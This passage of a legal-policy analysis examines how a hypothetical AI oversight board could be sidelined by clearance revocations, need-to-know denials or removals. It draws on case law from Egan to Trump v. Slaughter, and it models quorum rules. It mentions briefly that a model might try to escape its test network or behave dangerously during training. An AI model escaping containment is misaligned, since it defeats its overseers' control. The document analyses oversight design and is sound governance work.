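The Court also had no reason to consider a clearance denial meant to block oversight. The government's lawyers pointed out that no one had accused the Navy of using security as a pretext. They acknowledged that the MSPB had examined whether reorganizations and reassignments were genuine when employees called them a cover for dismissal, and they argued that the risk of arbitrary clearance denials was small. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to pursue constitutional claims, so courts can hear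 some disputes of this kind even when national security is involved.

*Egan* applies poorly to the refusals described in the previous section, because those concerned access to a single program. Blackmun defended deference mainly on the ground that a clearance is a prediction about a person, though he also mentioned the president's power to control access to information in general. An agency can refuse an inspector a model's training logs because her inspection doesn't require them, without predicting how she will behave.

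## Which challenges to a revocation the courts will hear

*Navy v. Egan* settled what a civil service board could review, but left open how judges should handle a lawsuit claiming that the government revoked a clearance for an unconstitutional reason. Most of the answer comes from the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, whose rulings would probably govern a suit by members of the model board. That court will sometimes review how an official reached a decision, but not whether the official was right to distrust a particular person. Recently, trial judges have also asked whether anyone made a security judgment at all.

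### Webster, Greenberg and Rattigan

*Webster v. Doe* reached the Supreme Court in the same year as *Egan*. A CIA electronics technician, known in court as John Doe, told the agency's security staff in 1982 that he was gay. A polygraph examiner told him he had answered every question truthfully. The director dismissed Doe anyway, under a 1947 law that let the director fire employees whenever he thought it "necessary or advisable".

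Doe argued that the dismissal broke federal law and violated his constitutional rights. The Court would not hear the argument that the director had misused his power under the 1947 law, because Congress had left the decision to his discretion and given judges no standard for reviewing it. But it let the constitutional claims go forward. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress must clearly state any intent to keep such claims out of court, and that it had not done so in the 1947 law. The CIA feared lawsuits would expose its secrets, but Rehnquist answered that the trial judge could control what evidence each side had to produce. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, denied that every constitutional complaint must have a remedy in court.

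*Webster* helps the model board less than it might seem, because Doe had lost his job and the Court was interpreting a statute about dismissals. The Court did not decide whether he could have sued if the CIA had kept him on but revoked his clearance.

The D.C. Circuit came closer to that question in *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993). Defense Department employees and their union objected to a clearance questionnaire, arguing that some questions invaded their privacy and could make them incriminate themselves. The government replied that *Egan* barred courts from reviewing the matter. Judge Raymond Randolph disagreed, because the employees were challenging how the department gathered information, not its judgment of any individual employee. He wrote that even if the president had unlimited power to decide who sees secrets, no one would think the president could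 order random searches without warrants to help make those decisions.

*Rattigan v. Holder* (2012) concerned the official who starts an investigation. Wilfred Rattigan, a Black Muslim of Jamaican descent, ran the FBI's office in Riyadh. After he complained of discrimination, a colleague reported him as a possible security risk. The bureau's Security Division investigated and let him keep his clearance. Rattigan sued under Title VII, the federal law against workplace discrimination, and a jury awarded him $300,000.

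The D.C. Circuit threw out the award but left Rattigan a narrow claim. The court read *Egan* as protecting decisions by trained security staff, not everything other employees do to prompt those decisions. But the government depends on employees to report their suspicions, and they might keep quiet if an honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Rattigan therefore had to prove that someone had reported him for a forbidden reason, knowing the information was false. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, would have barred the whole claim.

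Doe, the Pentagon employees and Rattigan all persuaded judges to hear at least part of their cases, but all eventually lost. Rattigan's suit lasted from 2004 to 2015. Even if *Egan* did not bar a board member's suit, the member would still have to prove what officials had done and why, and much of the evidence would be in the officials' files.

### Lee v. Garland

The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed polygraph tests, and he lost his job. Lee sued, alleging discrimination under Title VII and violations of the First and Fifth Amendments. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit refused to hear any of these claims.

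Lee's Title VII claim failed under the D.C. Circuit's earlier rulings. *Webster* made his constitutional claims harder to dismiss, but the court held that they raised a political question, an issue that courts decline to decide because the Constitution leaves it to Congress or the president. Ruling on them would have required a judge to decide whether the government's prediction about Lee was sound, and the court saw no workable legal standard for doing that.

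The court qualified this, finding no such standard "absent congressional action to restrict executive discretion in this area". A statute about overseers' access might supply one, which matters a great deal to the model board. Lee had no such statute to rely on, so the D.C. Circuit did not have to say how specific Congress would need to be.

*Lee* also left *Greenberg* in place. The Pentagon employees in *Greenberg* complained of having to answer unconstitutional questions, which would harm them whether or not they got their clearances. Lee's injuries, however, came from the revocation, and he disputed the reasons for it.

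Courts disagree about whether this barrier limits their jurisdiction, though the plaintiff usually loses either way. In *Oryszak v. Sullivan* (2009), a Secret Service agent challenged her revocation under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for suing federal agencies. The D.C. Circuit held that it had jurisdiction but that she had no valid claim. Other courts have treated *Egan* as a limit on jurisdiction, which the government can't waive and judges must raise even if no one else does.

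An older case from Pennsylvania shows how hard it is to prove retaliation when the government cites a security reason. Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born physicist at a nuclear laboratory, had publicly criticized the FBI and American foreign policy. The Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008, and a senior official certified that giving him the usual hearing would damage national security. In 2010, the Third Circuit accepted that courts can hear constitutional claims about the revocation process. But it dismissed his case because a judge could not decide whether his speech was the real cause without weighing the department's security reasons.

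A plaintiff might do better by proving a general policy. Judge David Tatel wrote in a separate opinion in *Gill v. Department of Justice* (2017) that *Egan* would not bar a claim that the government had a practice of treating Muslims or naturalized citizens differently. Judges in the 2025 cases had to decide whether a president's order against a whole group was that kind of policy.

### The orders against four law firms

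In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, law firms whose clients or lawyers had angered him. The orders suspended the clearances of people at the firms, restricted their access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Four district judges in Washington struck the orders down in May and June.

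Judge Beryl Howell wrote in *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), her ruling in the Perkins Coie case, that no president had ever issued such an order against a law firm. She noted that in every case the government cited, expert examiners had assessed one person and made findings about them, which none had done here. The order invoked the "national interest", a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything. She reasoned that a court could hardly intrude on national security when the government had not claimed it as the motive.

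The other judges reached the same result on clearances, though not all of them found it obvious at first. When WilmerHale asked for emergency relief, the court left the clearance section in force, citing *Lee*, according to the Stanford Law Review symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*. It later decided it could review the section because the firm was challenging the president's process, "or lack thereof", and not the case against any particular lawyer. In Susman Godfrey's case, Judge Loren AliKhan held that *Lee* did not cover blanket revocations unconnected to national security.

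### The Zaid injunction

Mark Zaid, one of the fifteen people named in the March 2025 memorandum, made the same argument as an individual. On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to stop enforcing the memorandum against Zaid.

Ali accepted that he could not review a judgment that Zaid was a security risk, but found that no official had made one. He therefore treated Zaid's claims as objections to how his clearance was revoked. The government's lawyers had left *Greenberg* and *Rattigan* out of their main filing. When pressed, they argued that both cases should be limited to their particular facts, but Ali rejected that argument.

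He found that Zaid would probably win on three claims:

- Retaliation: Zaid had represented whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Ali found that this work was the only reason for the revocation.
- Due process: the revocation had damaged Zaid's career as a national security lawyer, and officials had publicly attacked his character without giving him any chance to respond.
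- Right to counsel: Zaid's clients had lost the lawyer they chose, for no legitimate reason.

Much of the proof came from the officials' own statements. Trump had called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested he be sued for treason. The director of national intelligence accused the people on the list of abusing public trust for political purposes in a press release, and agreed in an interview that the revocations had been "fun". Ali noted that a revocation alone does not usually count as an attack on someone's reputation. If the government had sent Zaid a short letter and said nothing in public, his due process claim would have been much weaker.

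Ali also allowed Zaid to pursue a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act that the agencies had broken their own rules, without deciding whether it would succeed. The government argued that the president's memorandum superseded those rules. Ali pointed out that the memorandum required agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included the executive orders on clearances. A president could try to avoid this problem by stating in the memorandum that the usual procedures do not apply, but that would not answer the constitutional claims.

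The injunction protected only Zaid, not the other people on the list. It still allowed agencies to suspend or revoke his clearance again for independent reasons through the ordinary process. On January 7, 2026, the government told the court that it would obey but left open the possibility of acting against his clearance again on new grounds, according to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*. The next week, Zaid announced in a post quoted in ABA Journal's *Whistleblower lawyer says his security clearance has been restored* that the government had restored his "access eligibility".

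### The government's answer

The government appealed all five rulings. On March 2, 2026, its lawyers said they would drop the four law firm appeals, then changed their minds, and the D.C. Circuit let the appeals continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The Justice Department filed its *Brief for Appellants* (2026) on March 6. In Zaid's appeal, the government argued that the Constitution commits clearance decisions to the executive branch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*.

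Judges Sri Srinivasan, Cornelia Pillard and Neomi Rao heard the cases together on May 14. Abhishek Kambli, for the Justice Department, told them that courts could not review a president's clearance order even if it targeted all Asians, Hispanics, Catholics or Jews. Curriden (2026), in *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*, quotes his answer: "It is not reviewable." Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports that he said the same would be true if a president revoked a clearance because its holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe.

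Kambli relied mainly on *Lee*. Paul Clement, who argued for the four firms, replied that *Lee* involved a decision about one person, whereas Trump had suspended the clearances of everyone at a firm, including people about to serve as military reserve officers. He mocked the idea that the president had personally weighed all thirteen guidelines for each of them. He also pointed to a fifth firm, Paul Weiss. Trump withdrew a similar order against it after a week, when the firm agreed to do millions of dollars of free legal work for causes he approved, though nothing in that deal made its lawyers more trustworthy with secrets.

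In Zaid's case, Kambli argued that an existing executive order does not bind the president, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The argument has some merit, since one president's order can't stop a later president from changing it. But it addresses only the claim that the revocation broke existing rules, because a president who repeals a procedure must still obey the First Amendment.

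The government's better argument is that Zaid's injuries came from the revocation. The employees in *Greenberg* objected to a questionnaire and would have had the same complaint if all of them had been cleared, whereas Zaid wanted his clearance back. In *Lee*, the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a First Amendment claim because it rested on injuries from a revocation and challenged the substance of the decision. Ali replied that Zaid had no substantive decision to challenge because no one had assessed him. That is a fair reading of *Lee*, but it extends *Greenberg* well beyond intrusive questions, and the appeals court could reject the extension without overruling either case.

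Rao seemed open to doing so. She questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the clearance dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. James Pearce of the Washington Litigation Group, who briefed reporters after the argument, thought she was unlikely to side with the government overall but saw the clearance sections as one of its best chances. The Justice Department had asked the judges to consider each section separately, so they could strike down the rest of the orders and still revive those sections.

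Bloomberg Government expected a ruling within weeks, but there was no news of one by late summer. If the government wins on clearances, anyone a president excludes by decree would lose their most promising claim. A decision for Zaid and the firms would make the trial judges' distinction binding in Washington, though the Supreme Court could still review the decision.

### Why an openly punitive order is easier to challenge

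As the law stood after the Zaid injunction, a president had a better chance in court if he revoked clearances one person at a time and gave a security reason. An order that names a group and says its members deserve to lose their access is evidence of motive, and shows that no one assessed them individually. If a security officer instead writes two pages about one person's foreign relatives, a judge in Washington will probably refuse to question that reason, even if the officer's superiors wanted the person removed for other reasons.

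The rule makes some sense, because a judge can tell from the record whether anyone reviewed an employee but has no good way to tell whether a cousin in Shanghai makes her too great a risk. Requiring an individual review also has some practical value. Someone has to investigate, write down reasons and sign them, and a career official asked to invent a case may refuse or leak. The law firms have thousands of employees, and no security office could have produced a plausible individual finding against each of them in a week.

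An oversight board is much smaller. Agencies already hold a file on every member with a clearance, and continuous vetting keeps adding to it. Most people who have worked in AI for twenty years will have foreign colleagues, old investments or an incomplete travel form. An official who wanted to revoke a member's clearance could probably find a reason, possibly a true one, that fits the thirteen guidelines.

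Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall has promised to file a lawsuit that may test which challenges the courts will hear, because the Pentagon gave a specific security reason for revoking his access. If *Lee* applies, a court could refuse to decide whether he did what the Pentagon alleges, and he would have to show that the process was flawed or that the accusation was a pretext.

Other recent rulings differ on how far judges will defer. In July 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit panel upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers fired over diversity-related assignments appeal their dismissals (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). Like *Webster*, the case involved firings. The government then asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*). In September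 the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Anthropic, though under a procurement law, not the clearance rules.

### One order against all five members

Suppose the model board votes to halt a training run at an intelligence agency, and a week later the president signs a one-page memorandum revoking all five members' clearances in the "national interest". This is close to what happened to Zaid. Any member could sue over the loss of her own clearance.

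Their claims would be weaker than Zaid's, however. He was a private lawyer, and the First Amendment plainly protects a lawyer's work in suing the government. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. That rule probably covers members of a federal board. If it does, the president could punish them for an official vote or inspection report without violating their freedom of speech. A member would have a stronger claim if she were punished for criticizing the program in a newspaper article written in her own name.

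A due process claim would also be difficult. The members would keep their positions and salaries, so they would have to show that the revocation had damaged their careers in some other way and that officials had publicly disparaged them. They could not bring the right-to-counsel claim because they have no clients.

They would have two other arguments. The first is that the agencies ignored the procedures in Executive Order 12968, which is the claim that Ali allowed Zaid to pursue. The second is that the memorandum defeated the statute that gives the board its power to inspect. Zaid had no such statute to rely on, and the board's statute might count as the congressional action that the D.C. Circuit found missing in *Lee*. No court seems to have decided a case like that, so the second argument's chances are hard to estimate.

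Zaid's case gives a rough idea of how long a challenge can take. The table measures time from the March 22, 2025 memorandum, and most of its dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*.

| Step | Date | Days since the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Zaid sues | May 5, 2025 | 44 |
| He asks for a preliminary injunction | May 21, 2025 | 60 |
| Ali holds a hearing | June 27, 2025 | 97 |
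| Ali grants the injunction | December 23, 2025 | 276 |
| The injunction takes effect | January 13, 2026 | 297 |
| The D.C. Circuit hears the appeal | May 14, 2026 | 418 |

The board's members could sue sooner than Zaid, who waited six weeks, but his case took almost six months to go from hearing to ruling. Emergency relief can come within days, though WilmerHale's experience suggests that judges hesitate to include clearances in it. The members would probably be shut out for six months to a year, or longer if an appeals court suspends the injunction while it considers the case. The training run they voted to halt could finish in that time.

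If the members won, they would regain their eligibility for classified information, but not necessarily get access to the program. The agency could still dispute their need-to-know, and its security office could immediately open individual reviews. Each member would also have to join the lawsuit, since a court might limit its order to the people who sued, as Ali did.

### Individual reviews of three members

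Now suppose nobody issues a memorandum. Over four months, security officials find that one board member failed to report a trip to Singapore, that another has a brother who works for a Chinese technology company, and that a third took a classified notebook home. Each receives a statement of reasons, replies, and loses the appeal. The three are a majority of the board and enough for a quorum.

The members could sue, but the case would probably end early under *Lee*. A judge would not be allowed to decide whether the brother was a real danger or whether a reprimand would have been enough for the notebook. The members might show that dozens of other officials had made similar mistakes and kept their clearances. That would be good evidence of pretext, but a court might say that comparing the cases requires the same judgment about risk that *Egan* leaves to the agency.

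Three narrower claims might survive:

- The agency skipped a required step, for example by withholding the reasons without a certification that disclosing them would harm national security.
- An official knowingly made a false report to start the review. *Rattigan* allows this under Title VII, which would help a member who was reported because of her race or religion, or because she had complained of discrimination, but not one who was reported for opposing the program.
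- The reviews followed a hidden policy of disqualifying members who voted against the agency. Judge Tatel's opinion in *Gill* gives some support to a claim of this kind, though his example involved religion and national origin.

The claim of a hidden policy would be the most valuable and the hardest to prove. The members would need evidence such as an email telling the security office to find a reason to revoke their clearances, and they would have to request it from an agency that could classify it. One member suing alone would have little evidence to show a judge. Three revocations soon after a contested vote would look more suspicious, so the members would do better to sue together.

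The agency's own appeals could take months before a lawsuit began. A trial judge might dismiss the case within a year, but a claim that survived could last for years, as Rattigan's did. If the member won because the agency had skipped a required step, the usual result would be a new review that included it. The same officials could keep the member's access suspended in the meantime and then reach the same decision.

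### Need-to-know denied to the whole board

The agency could also leave every clearance in place. Its program manager could write to the board that the members are trusted public servants but that their duties do not require the information in this special access program, and offer them a summary.

*Egan* and *Lee* apply poorly to this refusal, because no one has predicted how any member will behave. A judge could read the statute, see that the board may inspect classified AI programs, and decide whether this is one of them, without assessing whether the chair is loyal or careful with documents. Courts regularly answer questions like that. On the legal merits, this may be the board's best case of the three.

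But the board might have trouble finding anyone who could bring the challenge. Its members have suffered no personal loss, since they keep their clearances, pay and reputations. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to let individual members of Congress sue over a loss of power that belonged to Congress as an institution, and the government would argue that the same reasoning applies to the board's members. The board itself has been injured, but the Administrative Procedure Act gives the right to sue to a "person", which it defines to exclude federal agencies. The Justice Department, which would presumably be defending the program, also controls lawsuits by federal agencies unless a statute provides otherwise.

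If the board's statute let it go to court with its own lawyers, it would have to persuade a judge to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch. The government would argue that the president should settle it himself. The board could reply that Congress had made it independent to prevent him from doing so. Courts have sometimes heard disputes of this kind. In 1974, the Supreme Court enforced a special prosecutor's subpoena against President Nixon, but regulations issued by Nixon's own administration had given that prosecutor the power to contest the president's claims of privilege.

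A judge decided that the Al-Haramain lawyers needed the information and issued an order, but they never got it. Unlike them, the model board could rely on a statute. But the government could again refuse to hand anything over until it had appealed, and it could invoke the state secrets privilege. With one appeal, the case could easily last two years.

Winning this kind of case would help the board more than having a clearance restored, because the court would order the agency to read the board's members into the program. The order might not cover the board's engineers unless the statute mentioned staff. The agency could also move its next model to a new program under another name, and the board would have to start again.

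## What loss of access does to a board, compared with removal

A lawsuit over denied access could easily last two years, and the model board would have to keep working in the meantime. How much it could do would depend largely on its statute, especially on who counts toward a quorum and what happens to a program if the board reaches no decision.

### Three of five members lose access

Suppose an intelligence agency asks the model board to approve the training run for its next cyber model. A week before the vote, security officials suspend the clearances of three of the board's five members. All five still hold office, so the president has no vacancy to fill and the Senate has no nominee to question. But only two members can read the evidence, one short of the quorum of three.

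Legally, the board may still be able to act. An ordinary quorum rule counts the members who take part in a meeting, regardless of what they have read, and all five can still take part. But the two members with access can't share the file's classified contents with the other three, so most of the votes would come from people who had seen only its unclassified pages.

The two informed members might try to decide the matter themselves. In *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), the Supreme Court allowed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue an order when only three of the five took part, because a majority of a quorum can normally act for the whole body. One excluded member could perhaps wait outside while the two informed members discussed the evidence, then come in to complete the quorum and abstain. This would work only if the other two excluded members stayed away, since they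 could tie the vote. It would also leave the decision to the two people the agency had chosen not to exclude.

A court might also overturn a decision by members who haven't seen the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, though subordinates may sift and analyze it first. The excluded members could see neither the evidence nor a useful analysis of it. *Morgan* concerned a hearing required by statute, so it may not apply to a vote on a government program, but a contractor whose classified project the board had rejected could try to use it.

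### Counting only members with access

Congress could prevent uninformed votes by letting only members with access vote and count toward the quorum. Suspending three members' access would then leave the board unable to act, and the courts would probably enforce the quorum. The National Labor Relations Board also has five seats and a quorum of three. When it had only two members, they decided almost 600 cases under authority the board had delegated while it still had enough members. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the two had no power to decide those cases.

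Congress could instead set the quorum at a majority of whichever members have access. The table compares the three rules.

| Members without access | Three members in office | Three members with access | Majority of members with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can act, with one uninformed vote | Can act if three of the remaining four attend | Can act if three of the remaining four attend |
| 2 | Can act, with two uninformed votes | Can act only if all three attend | Can act if two of the three attend |
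| 3 | Can act, with three uninformed votes | Cannot act | Can act if both remaining members attend |
| 4 | Can act, with four uninformed votes | Cannot act | One member decides alone |
| 5 | Can act, with no informed votes | Cannot act | Cannot act |

An agency may be able to get the decision it wants by excluding only two members of a five-member board. Suppose the board leans three to two against a training run, and only members with access can vote. If two opponents lose access, the two supporters can outvote the remaining opponent and approve the run. She can still block approval by staying away if the quorum is three, but not if it is a majority of members with access, because the two supporters are then enough.

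Rules that tie votes to access are meant to ensure that members know what they are voting on, but they also let the people who control access choose who votes. If every member in office can vote, including the excluded opponents, the board still rejects the run, three to two.

### Losing twenty of thirty staff

Suppose all five members keep their access but twenty of the board's thirty staff lose theirs. The board still has a quorum, and its members can still read any file. But if the full staff needed eight weeks to check a training run, the remaining ten would need 24 weeks, and a three-month run would end long before they finished.

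That calculation assumes that any employee can do any part of the job. If the board employs twenty engineers and a total of ten lawyers, auditors and administrators, losing the engineers would leave it with no one who can read the logs.

Hiring replacements would be slow and expensive. The excluded employees would keep their jobs and salaries, so the board would need money for twenty more people or a reason to dismiss twenty who had done nothing wrong. New employees would also need clearances, and Top Secret cases took 148 days on average in early 2026. In that time, ten interchangeable employees would have done nearly 90% of the review.

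Firing the board's twenty engineers would probably attract more attention and an earlier court order than taking away only their access, which would give a court no mass dismissal to halt. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to fire more than 1,400 workers, a judge halted the plan. The full D.C. Circuit sent the case back in June 2026 so that the trial court could reconsider its injunction, according to Mealey's *Divided D.C. Circuit Grants Limited Remand In CFPB Firings Injunction Appeal* (2026).

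### When the board cannot act

The model board must approve a large training run before it starts, so an agency that leaves the board without a quorum stalls its own program.

If the default were reversed, an agency would notify the board and could start after sixty days unless the board objected. The same three suspensions would then let the run begin lawfully on day sixty-one, without anyone having to overrule the board or defend the program to it.

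| Situation | Program needs approval | Program may proceed unless the board objects |
|---|---|---|
| Too few members have access for a quorum | Program stalls | Program proceeds |
| Three members lack access but keep their votes | They can refuse approval | They can object, though a court might want evidence for the objection |
| Two of three opponents lose access and their votes | Board can approve, two to one | Board does not object |
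| Twenty staff lose access | A slow review delays the program | The deadline may pass before the review ends |

Requiring a board's approval protects the board well against total exclusion, but not against an agency that excludes only the members who oppose approval. An agency in a hurry has a strong reason to do this, because the remaining members can still grant a valid approval.

The protection also ends once the board approves a run, because the run then continues unless the board makes a new decision to stop it. An agency could keep every member cleared until the board approved a run, suspend three members' clearances the next day and finish training without an inspection. If the model behaved dangerously during training, the board might not find out, and even if it did, it would lack the votes to halt the run.

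The president could end a stall by ordering the agency to start without approval, much as Bush renewed the surveillance program in March 2004. But he would then have to openly break the board's statute or claim that the Constitution let him ignore it. If the board's silence counted as consent, he would not have to do either.

### What excluded members can still do

If an excluded member still has a vote, the strongest thing she can do is refuse approval, which requires no access. The three excluded members could vote against the run on the ground that the agency hadn't shown them it was safe. The agency would have difficulty arguing in court that they had ignored evidence it was withholding from them.

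All five members would also keep their authority over private laboratories' unclassified work. They could look for public traces of the classified program, such as power contracts or chip purchases, and ask suppliers about them. This might reveal how large a training run was, but probably not whether the model had tried to escape its test network.

Excluded members can also complain in public while keeping their official titles. Removed overseers sometimes get attention too. Travis LeBlanc, whom Trump removed from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, discussed the stakes in Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board Discusses What He Considers at Stake* and spoke at a technology policy conference that February. But an excluded member couldn't describe the secrets she had already seen, or even name a program whose existence was classified.

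She could tell Congress more, because the intelligence committees can receive classified information. If she reported that the board had inspected none of an agency's three large training runs, the committees would have something specific to ask about, and they could hold a hearing or threaten the agency's budget. They would have to be interested, though, and someone who hasn't seen the program can't tell them whether anything is wrong with it.

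### The law of removal after June 2026

These examples assume that the president can't fire the board's members at will. *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) allowed Congress to create boards on that assumption for about ninety years. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired an FTC member without giving any of the reasons the law allowed. The Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt because the FTC's work was mainly quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial rather than executive.

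In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices overruled whatever remained of that decision. President Trump had fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the statutory grounds for removal.

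Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC issues binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in federal court. He reasoned that these are executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to fire the people who use them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the majority had upset more than a century of law and left lower courts to guess which officials its reasoning covered.

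The model board's power to approve training runs would almost certainly count as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, which a board does when it forbids a company to train a model. Its power to rule on the government's own programs may be even harder to defend, since it would let officials the president can't fire veto the work of his intelligence agencies.

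The power to inspect has a somewhat better chance. Roberts noted that Congress sometimes creates offices without executive power, and he cited an earlier case that set aside powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A board that only inspected and reported could argue that it belongs in this category. But his examples of bodies that Congress had chartered without such power were the Boy Scouts of America, a florists' society and Georgetown University, which have little in common with an office that can demand an intelligence agency's training logs. He also mentioned the FTC's investigations in describing how it enforces the law.

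Losing the for-cause protection probably wouldn't abolish the board. Roberts pointed out in a footnote that in earlier cases the Court had struck out the unconstitutional limit on removal and left the rest of the statute in place. The model board would then keep its powers, but its members could lose their jobs after an unwelcome vote.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day, the Court kept the for-cause protection of the Federal Reserve's governors. Trump had tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a five-to-four majority let her stay while she challenged the firing. The majority traced the Federal Reserve's independence to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept largely outside presidential control.

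The Court also held that the president owed Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before removing her. The process need not be a trial, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), an exchange of written material might be enough. The justices didn't decide whether the allegations were true or would justify firing her.

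The Congressional Research Service describes *Cook* as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and thinks future cases may depend on whether an agency has a founding-era counterpart. It would be hard to find one for an AI oversight board.

### The privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest real example of what removing members does to an intelligence overseer. It reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy and, like the model board, has five seats and a quorum of three. On January 21, 2025, the White House emailed LeBlanc and another member, Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or be fired. Trump, who had nominated both in 2018, removed them when they refused. The chair was already due to leave, which left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member.

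The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work the members had already approved. Williams told a conference in February that the board had a limited "sub-quorum" workload, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025). The board advises and reports but doesn't license anything, so the intelligence agencies could continue their programs, and new programs would get no new board review.

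LeBlanc and Felten sued on February 24. They alleged that the "sole purpose and sole result" of the firings was to deny the board a quorum and keep information from Congress and the public, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The board's statute does not explicitly limit removal, but Judge Reggie Walton found that the board's independent design implied a limit. On May 21 he ordered the government to treat both men as members.

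The D.C. Circuit put that order on hold on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges thought the government would probably win because the president can remove officials at this level at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports that the Justice Department made a similar argument in its August brief. The department found it implausible that Congress had added a limit on removal without saying so when it rewrote the statute in 2007.

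In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). More than four months after that decision, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the courts to uphold the board's independence, which suggests that the appeal remained open.

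By then Felten had probably lost his seat because of the delay. His term had ended in January 2025, and Walton's order allowed him to stay only until January 29, 2026, or until the Senate confirmed a successor, whichever came first. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, so he could still return if he wins.

Because the privacy board only studies and reports, its case could show whether the Constitution lets Congress protect members of such a body from removal. But the judges may hold that the statute contains no such protection. The case would then end without settling the constitutional question, and anyone drafting a law for an AI inspector would still have to guess at the answer.

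### How exclusion and removal differ

The table compares the two methods for a board member who isn't at the Federal Reserve.

| | Exclusion | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds | A security concern for suspension, or a finding that she has no need-to-know | Probably none, if her agency has executive power |
| Publicity | Often none, especially if the program is secret | An empty seat and usually a news story |
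| Notice to Congress | No general requirement | No general requirement for board members |
| Speed | The same day | The same day, though the privacy board's members had two days to resign |
| Reversal | The agency can restore access at any time | A new nomination and Senate confirmation, or a court order |
| Effect on her vote | She keeps it unless the statute ties it to access | She loses it |
| Scope | Can cover one program | Covers all the board's work |

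Removing a member of most executive boards is now easier to justify in court, because the president doesn't need a reason. An agency that denies a member access normally needs at least a stated concern or a judgment about her duties, even if no court will examine it.

Congress has dealt with a similar problem for inspectors general. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, and since 2022 he has generally had to give notice before putting one on leave, which keeps the official in the post but unable to do the work. But Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general without notice in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and fire them again.

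Exclusion is easier to reverse than removal, which makes it more useful as a threat. An agency can suspend a member's access in March and restore it in June, after the vote the agency was worried about, and she may be more cautious the next time. In *Cook*, Roberts worried that if any alleged misstep could justify removal, a governor would have this in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote". A member with an incomplete foreign-travel form has the same reason to worry about her clearance.

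### When exclusion adds something to removal

A president who wants members of the model board gone and can lawfully fire them has little need to cut off their access. Suppose again that three members oppose a training run and two support it. If he fires two of the opponents, the remaining three members are a quorum, whichever quorum rule the board uses, and they approve the run by two votes to one. Cutting off the same two members' access would have that effect only if they also lost their votes.

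The president still has to be careful how many members he fires. Removing three would leave the board without a quorum, and if the program needed the board's approval, it would stall until the Senate confirmed someone new. This is one reason to threaten members instead of replacing them. Quorum rules have survived *Slaughter* so far. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies.

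A president might still prefer exclusion to removal if he wanted the board to keep looking independent. LeBlanc said the removals at the privacy board had harmed relations with Europe over privacy. European officials had relied on the board as evidence that someone independent was watching American surveillance. A government might also want to show allies a complete AI oversight board. It could keep all five members, let them inspect companies and exclude them only from its own most secret program.

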